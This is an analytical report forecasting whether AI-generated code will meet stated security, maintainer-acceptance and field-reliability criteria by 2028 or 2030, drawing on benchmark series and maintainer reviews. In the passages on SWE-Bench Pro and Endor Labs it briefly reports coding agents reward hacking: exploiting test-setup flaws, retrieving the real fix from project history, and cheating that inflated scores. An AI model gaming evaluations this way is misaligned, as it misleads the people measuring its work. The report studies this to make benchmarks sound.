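# Will AI-written code improve enough by 2028 or 2030 to change the verdict on its quality?

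## What is being forecast, and what would count as a changed verdict

AI-written code is program text that a language model produces in place of a human programmer. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. Early coding assistants completed single lines, but current ones carry out whole tasks, and their use has spread fast. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 count in which 22% to 29% of about 128,000 active projects on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, showed traces of such tools. Inside Google, AI generated 29% of newly submitted code of known origin in April 2025 and 69% in March 2026, according to *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026).

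The quality verdict is the overall judgement on whether AI-written code is as correct, secure, maintainable and dependable as its users need, measured against a stated baseline. In late 2026 that verdict is mixed. The code usually does what people asked for, but it has more security holes and maintenance problems than its success rate would suggest. The forecast is about whether this will still be true at the end of 2028 and at the end of 2030.

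### How agents write code and how people check it

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a test runner. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a deliberately small one, called Ark, to show how such agents work. Its core is a loop of 18 lines. On each pass, Ark sends the model the task, standing instructions and a record of everything done so far, because the model retains nothing between requests. The model replies with one action, such as listing the files, reading one, searching for a phrase or running the tests. Ark carries out the action, adds the output to the record and repeats the loop. When the model judges the task complete, it returns a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Commercial agents such as Claude Code and Codex are far larger but use the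 same loop.

In a shared project, the patch usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main copy of the code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process, in which other people read the change line by line and comment, automated checks run, the author revises, and somebody merges the result. A maintainer decides which changes enter a project, and a change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it.

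The main automated check is the test suite, a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the software on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. A suite tests only the cases somebody thought of. Programmers track its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but even full coverage leaves most possible inputs untried.

SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark for coding models, takes its tasks from past changes to real projects. The model gets a description of a change and must write the code for it. It passes if the new feature's tests succeed and nothing that worked before has stopped working. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some had tests so strict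 that they rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones. So a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the code was right, and a rising score is only loose evidence of rising quality.

Security needs separate tests, because a program can do everything its users asked and still let an attacker in. Static analysis scans the code for patterns known to be dangerous, without running it. A dynamic security test runs the program on an input built to attack it and records whether the attack works. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to use both. Static scanning alone can miss a lot. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on code from the assistant GitHub Copilot in which a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%.

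Their own study uses dynamic tests. In one, for example, the program must write a message to a log file. Nearly every model's code writes the message exactly as received, which passes the functional test. But the code is insecure, because an attacker can forge an extra log entry by sending a message that contains a line break.

The functionality-security gap is the share of a model's programs that pass functional tests but fail security tests. If 90 programs in 100 work, and 75 of those also pass the security tests, the gap is 0.15. A simpler figure, the security pass rate, is the share of programs in which a test finds none of the weaknesses it covers. It is easier to misread because a program that does nothing would also pass.

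### The four parts of quality

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks, depending on which aspect of quality was measured and how. A single grade would hide these differences, so four parts of the verdict are worth keeping separate.

Functional correctness is whether code does what was asked, and people usually judge it by running tests. The current verdict is good for requirements the task states and poor for those it leaves out. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) found that eleven models resolved 61% of their tasks on average but prevented only 15% of the defects that the task description did not mention.

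Security is whether an attacker can use the code to do harm. Models are getting better at writing secure code, but none is good at it yet. The newest flagship models still have gaps of 0.13 to 0.28 on tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues.

Maintainability is how well people or other agents can modify and extend the code later. Poor maintainability creates technical debt, which is the future work caused by code that functions now but is hard to understand, change or extend. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a programmer reports that an agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines, and that getting it to shorten and simplify them took four hours. The verdict on maintainability is "somewhat worse than human code", based on thinner evidence than the verdict on security. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that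 agents fail a follow-up task more often when they build on an agent's code than on a person's.

Dependability in operation is whether the code keeps working once real users depend on it. This is where AI-written code compares best. At Google, engineers revert it slightly less often than human code, though it fails more builds and draws more objections from reviewers on the way to release. (A build is the step that turns source code into a running program.)

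### As good as what?

These verdicts all depend on a baseline, and people who argue about AI code often use different ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security test finds holes in 6 of every 100 functions a model writes. Human programmers doing the same tasks leave holes in 8 of 100, or in 3 of 100 when they also run a modern scanner and have a colleague review the result. The same model-written code then fails against a baseline of zero defects, passes against unchecked human code, and fails against human code that has been scanned and reviewed.

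Zero defects is the wrong standard for most software, because human work does not meet it either. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had maintainers review patches without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written patches, all of which the projects had already merged.

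Comparable human code is the natural baseline, but it is hard to define, and even a careful match can give different results in different programming languages. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, paired human functions with AI versions written from the same descriptions. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand and often get it wrong, the human versions had more of the severe memory errors.

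Checked human code is the most demanding realistic baseline. Comparing raw AI output with it shows whether a team can skip the checking, but not whether AI or humans write better code. Answering that second question requires running both kinds of code through the same tools.

### From defects written to defects released

Checking matters so much because users only meet the defects that get past it. A simple identity ties the pieces together:

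defects released = number of changes × defects per change × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is an old measure of the share of defects that a team finds and fixes before release. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) tabulates averages from more than 13,000 US projects. Mistakes in requirements average 1.00 per function point (a unit of software size). Teams remove 77% of them, so 0.23 per function point reach the customer.

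Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, with one defect in every five changes, and catches 80% of the defects. Its models then improve enough to halve the defects per change, while its output doubles.

| Scenario | Changes a month | Defects per change | Catch rate | Defects released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.20 | 80% | 40 |
| Half the defects, twice the output | 2,000 | 0.10 | 80% | 40 |
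| The same, with overloaded reviewers | 2,000 | 0.10 | 70% | 60 |
| The same, with better checking | 2,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 20 |

In the second row, the code is twice as good, but the total is still 40 problems a month. Someone judging a single change would see a clear improvement, while the security team that patches the released code would see as many problems as before. Both are right, so a forecaster has to specify whether the forecast is about the rate of problems or the total. The quality verdict is about the rate, so it can improve while the total stays flat or grows.

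The last two rows show how much the result depends on the catch rate. The catch rate is also unlikely to stay constant as the other terms change, since twice as many changes means twice as much to review. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls this added load a "verification tax" and counts a change as useful output only once it has passed review, testing, security checks and deployment, so code that users have not had time to check does not yet count.

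### Criteria for the end of 2028 and of 2030

The verdict will have changed if three things hold at the date in question. Each is strict enough to fail.

1. The newest models rarely write working but insecure code. "Rarely" needs a number, and a gap below 0.05 is a reasonable one: fewer than one program in twenty, well under half the best current figure. The test should be dynamic, allow a single attempt, and use tasks that the models have not seen in training. The flagships of several developers should meet it, since one good model would say little about the rest. The prompt should not mention security either. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that a generic instruction to follow security best practices improved results substantially on one type of task, and many users will never give it.

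2. Maintainers accept AI changes as often as human ones. This has to come from blind review. Everyday acceptance figures mix quality with policy: *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) records maintainers closing pull requests because the project restricts AI contributions, because they object to them on principle, or because the change "looks AI". Many gave no reason at all. Parity would also mean a rate near the 68% that human patches earned in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, and it should not depend on giving one side more chances to revise than the other.

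3. Matched field data show no excess of defects or reverts. "Matched" means changes of similar size and kind within the same projects, because projects that use agents heavily differ from those that don't. Milanese and colleagues give a clean example from another measure. Across all projects together, agent-supported and human changes touched test code almost equally often (60.1% against 59.4%). Within the same project and at equal size, the odds were 1.65 times higher for the agent-supported ones.

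The field criterion is the easiest to satisfy by accident. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-analysed how soon developers modify merged code, changing one measurement choice after another. For code from the autonomous agent Devin, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis across projects showed earlier modification than for human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 did when the statistics allowed for similarities between lines from the same project. A result that depends this much on the method can't settle the question either way, and neither can a study too small to detect a difference. Meeting the criterion requires data good enough to rule out a sizeable excess (say, 10%) and a finding that holds under other reasonable ways of measuring.

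Functional correctness is not a separate criterion because it affects all three. Insecure code counts towards the gap only if it works, and neither maintainers nor users tolerate broken code for long.

Published evidence lags behind the models. METR's study came out in March 2026, but its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous autumn. Google's data run to April 2026 and combine a year's worth of model generations. The field studies available at the end of 2028 will therefore mostly describe code from 2027 or early 2028. Evidence could show that the security criterion has been met a year or more before it shows the same for the field criterion, even if the code improved on both at the same time.

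The answers may also differ for more lasting reasons. Many developers don't use frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, but smaller and cheaper ones. Where the two sizes clearly differed in Santos de Moura and colleagues' comparisons, the smaller models were usually less secure. Frontier models also vary widely. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which grades work on 100 expert-written tasks roughly as a maintainer would, found a 35-point gap between the best and worst of seven models. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents wrote less secure code when the existing code around it was insecure, so old software with insecure code is likely to get less secure additions whichever model is used.

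The verdict also depends on what the software is for. In routine work, such as an internal report or a small website, most of what users need is capability, meaning how hard a task a model can complete at least some of the time, because somebody notices the failures and asks again. A payment system or a medical device depends on reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably the model succeeds on tasks within its capability. The sensible baseline there is checked human code or something stricter, since even one bad change in a thousand could be too many for a medical device, though ten might draw no complaints on a small website.

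## Repeated security tests of successive models

The security criterion is a gap below 0.05, so a forecaster needs to know how fast models are approaching it. The most direct evidence comes from tests that give the same tasks to successive generations of models. Two large series of such tests seem to disagree. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes a security pass rate that has hardly changed in a year. Santos de Moura and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum, found that all seven model families they followed now write more secure code than before.

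### A flat average

Veracode, which sells security scanning, tests models on 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. In each task, the model receives a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The weaknesses are log injection (the forged log entry described earlier), outdated cryptography, SQL injection (text from a user can rewrite a database query), and cross-site scripting (text from a user can plant a script in a web page that other people open). Every task can be completed securely or insecurely, and the prompt never mentions security. Veracode runs its static analyser on the result and checks that the code compiles, but not that it works.

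The average pass rate was 55% in the first report, which covered more than 100 models in July 2025. It was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% that summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the summer round, 68%, while six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. These figures describe code that models write unaided. They don't measure the rate at which flaws reach production, as The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out.

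The results by weakness explain why so many models land just above 50%.

| Weakness | Average pass rate, 2025 report | Average pass rate, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated cryptography | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% |

Each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so a model that gets every cryptography and SQL task right and everything else wrong scores 50%. Most models are close to that point. Further progress on cryptography and SQL can add only a few points, so the average will stay in the fifties until models start to avoid the other two weaknesses.

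Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) offers a reason for the low scores on the hard half. The safe way to write a database query works for any data, so a model can learn to use it every time. But to write a log entry or a web page safely, a programmer has to know which variables hold text from users, and a model that sees only one function can't tell. By 2026 Veracode was calling this an architectural limitation that more training data would not solve.

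Veracode's own leaderboard is evidence against that conclusion. A model that secures every task in the easy half still needs to secure 36% of the hard tasks to score 68%. GPT-5.5 secured at least that share of the hard tasks, with no more context than its rivals had. GPT-5 Mini, which set the record of 72% in 2025, must have secured at least 44%. A cautious programmer can clean up any text before logging it, whatever its source, and some models evidently do this some of the time.

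The results vary less by language, except that Java averages only 30%, compared with 63% for Python, 58% for C# and 57% for JavaScript. But Java is also the only language with a clear upward trend. All these breakdowns pool models going back to 2023, so they are slow to show change. If 100 older models averaged 15% on cross-site scripting and eleven new ones averaged 30%, the pooled average would still be under 17%.

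### Tests that run the code

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, built a set of tests that attack the code while it runs, after finding that static analysis both missed insecure code and flagged secure code. In one example, a rule in a leading scanner caught two insecure versions of a web-address check, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure version as dangerous.

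Their 119 tasks cover 31 kinds of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task is to write one function and comes with a functional test and a security test. The descriptions make the risky part clear, for instance by stating that a value comes from a user, but never mention security.

Testing security and functionality on the same program matters. SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code, had looked successful when researchers measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. On CWEval, SafeCoder cut the share of programs that were both working and secure from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

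Santos de Moura and colleagues gave these tasks to 32 models from OpenAI, Google and five Chinese developers whose models anyone can download and run. They included three successive versions from each model family, and smaller versions where these existed. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, which gave them 380,800 programs to test.

Their main measures are func@1, the chance that a single attempt passes the functional test, and func-sec@1, the chance that it passes both tests. Each is an average over the tasks, and the gap is func@1 minus func-sec@1. Take a model that writes 100 programs for each of three tasks, with these invented results:

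| Task | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|
| Write a log entry | 100 | 0 |
| Query a database | 90 | 90 |
| Unpack an archive | 80 | 60 |

Here func@1 is (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.90, func-sec@1 is (0 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.50, and the gap is 0.40.

The study also reports func@50 and func-sec@50, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds. If p of n programs pass on a task, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

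1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The model in the example would produce a working program for all three tasks within 50 attempts, but a secure one for only two of them, so its gap would be 0.33. With one attempt, the gap includes occasional slips. With fifty, most of those disappear and what remains is mainly the tasks that the model almost never gets right.

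### Slow and uneven gains

Every family's newest flagship had a higher func-sec@1 than its first, but none closed the single-attempt gap. Among the newest flagships, GPT-5.6 Sol had the narrowest gap (0.13) and Gemini 3.1 Pro the widest (0.28). The table shows how much the gap has changed since each family's first version. A minus sign means the gap narrowed.

| Developer | Months from first to newest version | Change by middle version | Change by newest version |
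|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 | −0.205 | −0.175 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | −0.011* | −0.094 |
| MiniMax | 5 | +0.010* | −0.056 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 10 | +0.005* | −0.050 |
| Z.ai | 11 | −0.014* | −0.046 |
| Moonshot | 7 | +0.005* | −0.037 |
| Google | 24 | −0.065 | −0.027* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Dividing the total change by the time it took gives a rough annual rate. Five of the seven families narrowed the gap by 0.05 to 0.08 a year. MiniMax's narrowed it faster, but over only five months, and Google's narrowed it by little more than 0.01 a year.

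OpenAI's progress was uneven. The gap fell from 0.30 with GPT-4o, in May 2024, to about 0.10 with GPT-5, in August 2025, the lowest figure for any flagship in the study. It had not narrowed further eleven months later, when it was 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study compares each version only with the first, so it is unclear whether that small increase is more than noise.

The gap in Google's row understates how much its models improved. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94 and func-sec@1 from 0.38 to 0.66, the largest security gain of any family. The gap barely changed because both figures rose by a similar amount. But people mostly keep code that works, and the share of Gemini's working programs that were insecure fell from 45% to 30%, an improvement a user would notice.

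Smaller models don't always do worse than larger ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a gap about 0.05 narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more expensive. But OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writes less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that cause the most trouble.

Some of the measured progress may come from memorization. CWEval has been public since January 2025, so its tasks and sample solutions could have entered the training data of most of these models. If they did, the true rate of improvement could be lower than the table suggests.

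In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues had earlier run the same tasks on four versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. They generated ten programs per task and reported the gap at ten attempts. For the last version tested in each family, the gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout.

The paper describes the gains of GPT and Claude as "practically marginal" and cites a narrowing of about 5 points, which is roughly the change from the first version to the second in each series. Over all four versions, its own statistical model gives a narrowing of about 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude, which is hard to call marginal. Llama did not improve significantly, and the paper takes this as a sign that open models in general were stagnating. The Bochum results contradict that, since all five open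 families tested there narrowed their gaps.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Nearly all the models fail on log injection and the related flaw of HTTP response splitting. A web server's reply begins with a list of headers, one per line. If a program copies a user's text into a header without removing line breaks, an attacker can add more headers or replace the page itself. Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of the failing code and found that it often checks the header's type carefully but then inserts its value unchanged.

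Preventing response splitting takes a single step, removing the line breaks. GPT-5 protected more than half of its working programs against it, though OpenAI's newest models lost part of that gain. The failures are more likely to come from a habit picked up in training than from a lack of skill.

These two mistakes also limit how far the overall gap can fall. CWEval tests both in all five languages, so they account for at least ten of its 119 tasks. A model that always writes working but insecure code on those ten has a gap of at least 0.08, even if it is perfect on everything else, so it can't get below 0.05. But if OpenAI trained specifically against these two mistakes, one update might remove about half of its remaining gap. The score would then improve much faster than the security of the code as a whole, which is a good reason to use unseen tasks for the criterion.

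New models also make mistakes that earlier ones avoided. In one task, the program must search a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Older models wrote code that looks for the pattern as exact text. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write code that treats it as a regular expression, a formula describing the text to match. This makes the search more flexible, but it also lets an attacker supply an expression that keeps the program busy almost indefinitely.

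Memory errors in C show a similar reversal. In Cannavale and colleagues' test, code from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never read past the end of a block of memory, whereas every working program from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on the relevant tasks. Cannavale and colleagues blame the more elaborate, optimised code that newer models write. The size of the swing is less alarming than it looks, because CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, and one change in how a model writes code can move a rate from 0% to 100%. Still, the regressions show that an upgrade can make particular kinds of code less safe even when code becomes safer on average.

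Part of the risk depends on the programming language and its libraries. When the task is to verify a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of those in C are insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signing algorithm before it decodes a token, which happens to prevent the attack. When the task is to read a common configuration format, 80% of the working Python programs are insecure but none of the JavaScript ones are, because the JavaScript library is safe by default. So AI-written code could become safer without any change in the models if library authors made the secure option the default.

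### Why one series is flat and the other rises

Veracode's headline figure is an average over the new models in each round, including cheap ones. Some product lines improved. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in summer 2026, up from 51% for Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61%, up from 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's scores rose from 59% for GPT-4.1 to 70% for GPT-5, fell back to about 59% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then rose to 68% for GPT-5.5. The leading score fell from 72% to 68%, a difference of about three tasks out of 80, which is too small to show that the best models got worse.

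The choice of weaknesses makes a larger difference. Log injection and cross-site scripting make up half of Veracode's test. CWEval covers 31 weaknesses, and the models improved on many that Veracode leaves out, such as letting an attacker choose which address a server contacts. The context in the task descriptions also matters. OpenAI's newest flagship model never wrote code vulnerable to cross-site scripting in the Bochum tests, where the descriptions are written to make the risk visible. Veracode deliberately removes that kind of context.

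The tests also detect flaws differently. Veracode's scanner looks for code that lets untrusted data through, while CWEval checks whether one particular attack works. An unusual defence may stop the attack but still fail the scan. A weak defence could stop CWEval's attack but not a more sophisticated one, so Cannavale and colleagues treat the gaps they report as lower bounds.

Many newer models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. On Veracode's test, reasoning models average 56%, against 51% for the others. GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, its non-reasoning counterpart from the same generation, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that the extra steps act as an internal code review.

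Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the CWEval results don't show the same pattern. All of DeepSeek's models in the Bochum study ran without reasoning, yet DeepSeek's gap narrowed the second most. Google switched from non-reasoning to reasoning models, and its gap barely changed. Cannavale and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2 to keep the comparison with older versions fair, and its single-attempt gap was still only 0.144, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on. Reasoning probably helps some models with some weaknesses, but models can improve without it, and adding it doesn't guarantee improvement.

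The prompts in neither series include an instruction to write secure code. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of adding one to the prompts for 2024 models, a sentence asking for secure code without vulnerabilities, and the results were mixed. On a single attempt, func-sec@1 rose by about 4 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose by less than one for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell by almost 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models may respond better, but Santos de Moura and colleagues left that test for later work.

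### Agents working on larger tasks

Coding agents now write much more than single functions. *BAXBENCH* (2025) moved to testing complete backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server and handles requests from strangers. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks, and attacks the finished programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded against around half of the backends that worked.

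The best recent series on real projects comes from Endor Labs, another seller of security tools. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* builds on a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. An agent's work counts as secure only if it passes both the functional and the security tests, as with func-sec@1. The comparison below keeps the agent software constant within each group because the software affects the result. Compagna (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 scored 19% for secure solutions in Anthropic's Claude Code and 29% in Cursor, a rival product.

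| Agent software and model | Works | Works and is secure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 0.60 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 0.41 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 0.41 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 0.50 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 0.41 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 0.40 |
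| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 0.48 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 0.48 |

In September, Compagna (2026) published scores for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra that are newer than anything in the Veracode or Bochum series. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a slightly higher secure score of 37.4%.

These gains are much faster than those on single functions. With Claude Code, the share of tasks with a secure solution more than quadrupled between a test in February 2026 and one published in September. Among working solutions, the share that were secure rose from 12% with Opus 4.5 to 42% with Fable 5.1. OpenAI's models stayed at the same level for three versions and then improved by 14 points.

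The gap, however, is about 0.5 for both of the newest models, which is ten times the threshold in the security criterion and wider than for some of their predecessors. The newest models solve many more tasks than earlier ones did, but a large share of the additional solutions are insecure. Small single-function tests therefore make the models look closer to the criterion than they are.

The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Endor Labs found that cheating by agents and flaws in its own grading had inflated some earlier results, so it regraded them. It also excludes some tasks from the score because it considers them unfair measures of secure coding. In the GPT-6 Astra run, it flagged 16 solutions as possible cheating but cleared all of them. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but a rise from 8% to 37% is too large to dismiss as a grading problem.

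### The missing human baseline

Neither Veracode nor the groups using CWEval gave their tasks to human programmers, so a gap of 0.13 could be better or worse than ordinary human work. Peng and colleagues supply a working, secure solution for every CWEval task, so a gap of zero is possible. But that is a much higher standard than what a typical developer would write from the same description, which doesn't mention security, and without a colleague's review.

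## Patches judged by the standards of project maintainers

Maintainers can judge AI-written and human-written changes by the same standards, so their decisions can provide the human baseline that the security tests lack. They also notice problems that tests don't check for, such as copied code, a fix in the wrong place, or a style that clashes with the project's. But careful review is slow and expensive, and most well-known trends in AI coding are based on automated tests.

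### What a passing score leaves out

The usual test used to be SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI decided that it no longer gave a useful signal because its design was flawed and test material had leaked into the models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation after the audit described earlier.

The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included tests that were too strict or too lenient, and task descriptions that omitted something the tests required or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The lenient tests matter most here because they pass unfinished work. The engineers found them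 in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

The top score depends partly on broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6% on the agents' count. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks, or 14 on the engineers' count. Some of those solutions may be good, but others may be incomplete or may match an unstated requirement only because the model had seen the original fix.

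Agents can also find the answer instead of working it out, a simple form of reward hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents runs in which agents exploited flaws in one version of the test setup. The Center's corrected version blocks network access and hides the project's earlier change history, which can contain the real fix.

Better tests would solve these problems, but they would still measure only whether the code works.

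### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR measured how much difference a maintainer's judgement makes. Five models, released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, had written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of these patches, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches, mixed in with the others, that the projects had merged years before.

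On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged a patch for only about 21%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the maintainers also rejected 15 of the 47 human patches. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by the human rate of 68%, so a model whose patches are approved for 34% of tasks scores 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates are 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it appears in all three projects.

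The human rate is much less certain. With only 47 patches, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81% because of sampling error alone, which METR's error bars leave out. Maintainers rated about half of the rejected human patches at least 80% of the way to mergeable. When METR repeated the analysis, counting every patch rated that highly as a pass, the models' scores were again roughly half of what the tests suggested.

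The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, such as those that were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in patches that had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now worked and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. The merge rate doesn't reflect a shift to milder failures, because it counts a patch rejected for a clumsy variable name the same as one that crashes.

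Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the results as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Other conditions favoured the models. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. The tasks were also small, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average.

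### The dispute over the trend

METR's test scores rose from 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). A straight line fitted to the scores of all five models rises by about 28 points a year. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, or by roughly 19 points a year.

METR says it has only weak evidence that test scores rise faster than merge rates. The difference in speed has a standard error of 5.5 points and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, merge rates rise faster than test scores.

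One critic refitted the merge rates and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The critic used leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each curve to four of the five models at a time and testing how well it predicted the fifth. Each curve received a Brier score, here the average squared error, so lower is better. A gently rising line scored 0.0129, a single step up in late 2024 scored 0.0117, and a constant scored 0.0100.

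The ranking is correct, but the conclusion is much too strong. The square roots of those scores give typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 points, so the constant's error is less than 1.5 points smaller than the line's. Each merge rate is based on 95 tasks, and that sample size alone gives it a standard error of about 4 points before adjustment and 6 or 7 after.

The method also puts the line at a disadvantage. Four of the five models came out between February and September 2025. When the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is left out, the line is fitted to those seven months and then extended back another eight, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. A constant avoids this problem, but it implies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as good as the four later models, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of a large increase between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor.

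The choice of models also affects the trend. GPT-5 came late in the period and was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so it lowers the end of any trend line. The last model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from Anthropic's middle tier, while the two before it are flagships. The data stop just before the releases that many programmers describe as a clear step up, starting with Claude Opus 4.5. METR's study is good evidence about the level of merge rates in 2025, but it can't show whether they were rising or flat during that year, and it has no data on 2026.

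### FrontierCode

In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a newer benchmark that covers those later models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain those projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

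The criteria cover whether the patch works, breaks nothing else, passes the project's style checks, stays within scope and follows the project's conventions. The grader also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code. They must fail there, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that fails any of them. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. The average score is therefore never higher than the share of patches a maintainer would merge, and is usually lower. If 60% of patches pass every blocker and those patches score 75% on average, the overall score is 45%.

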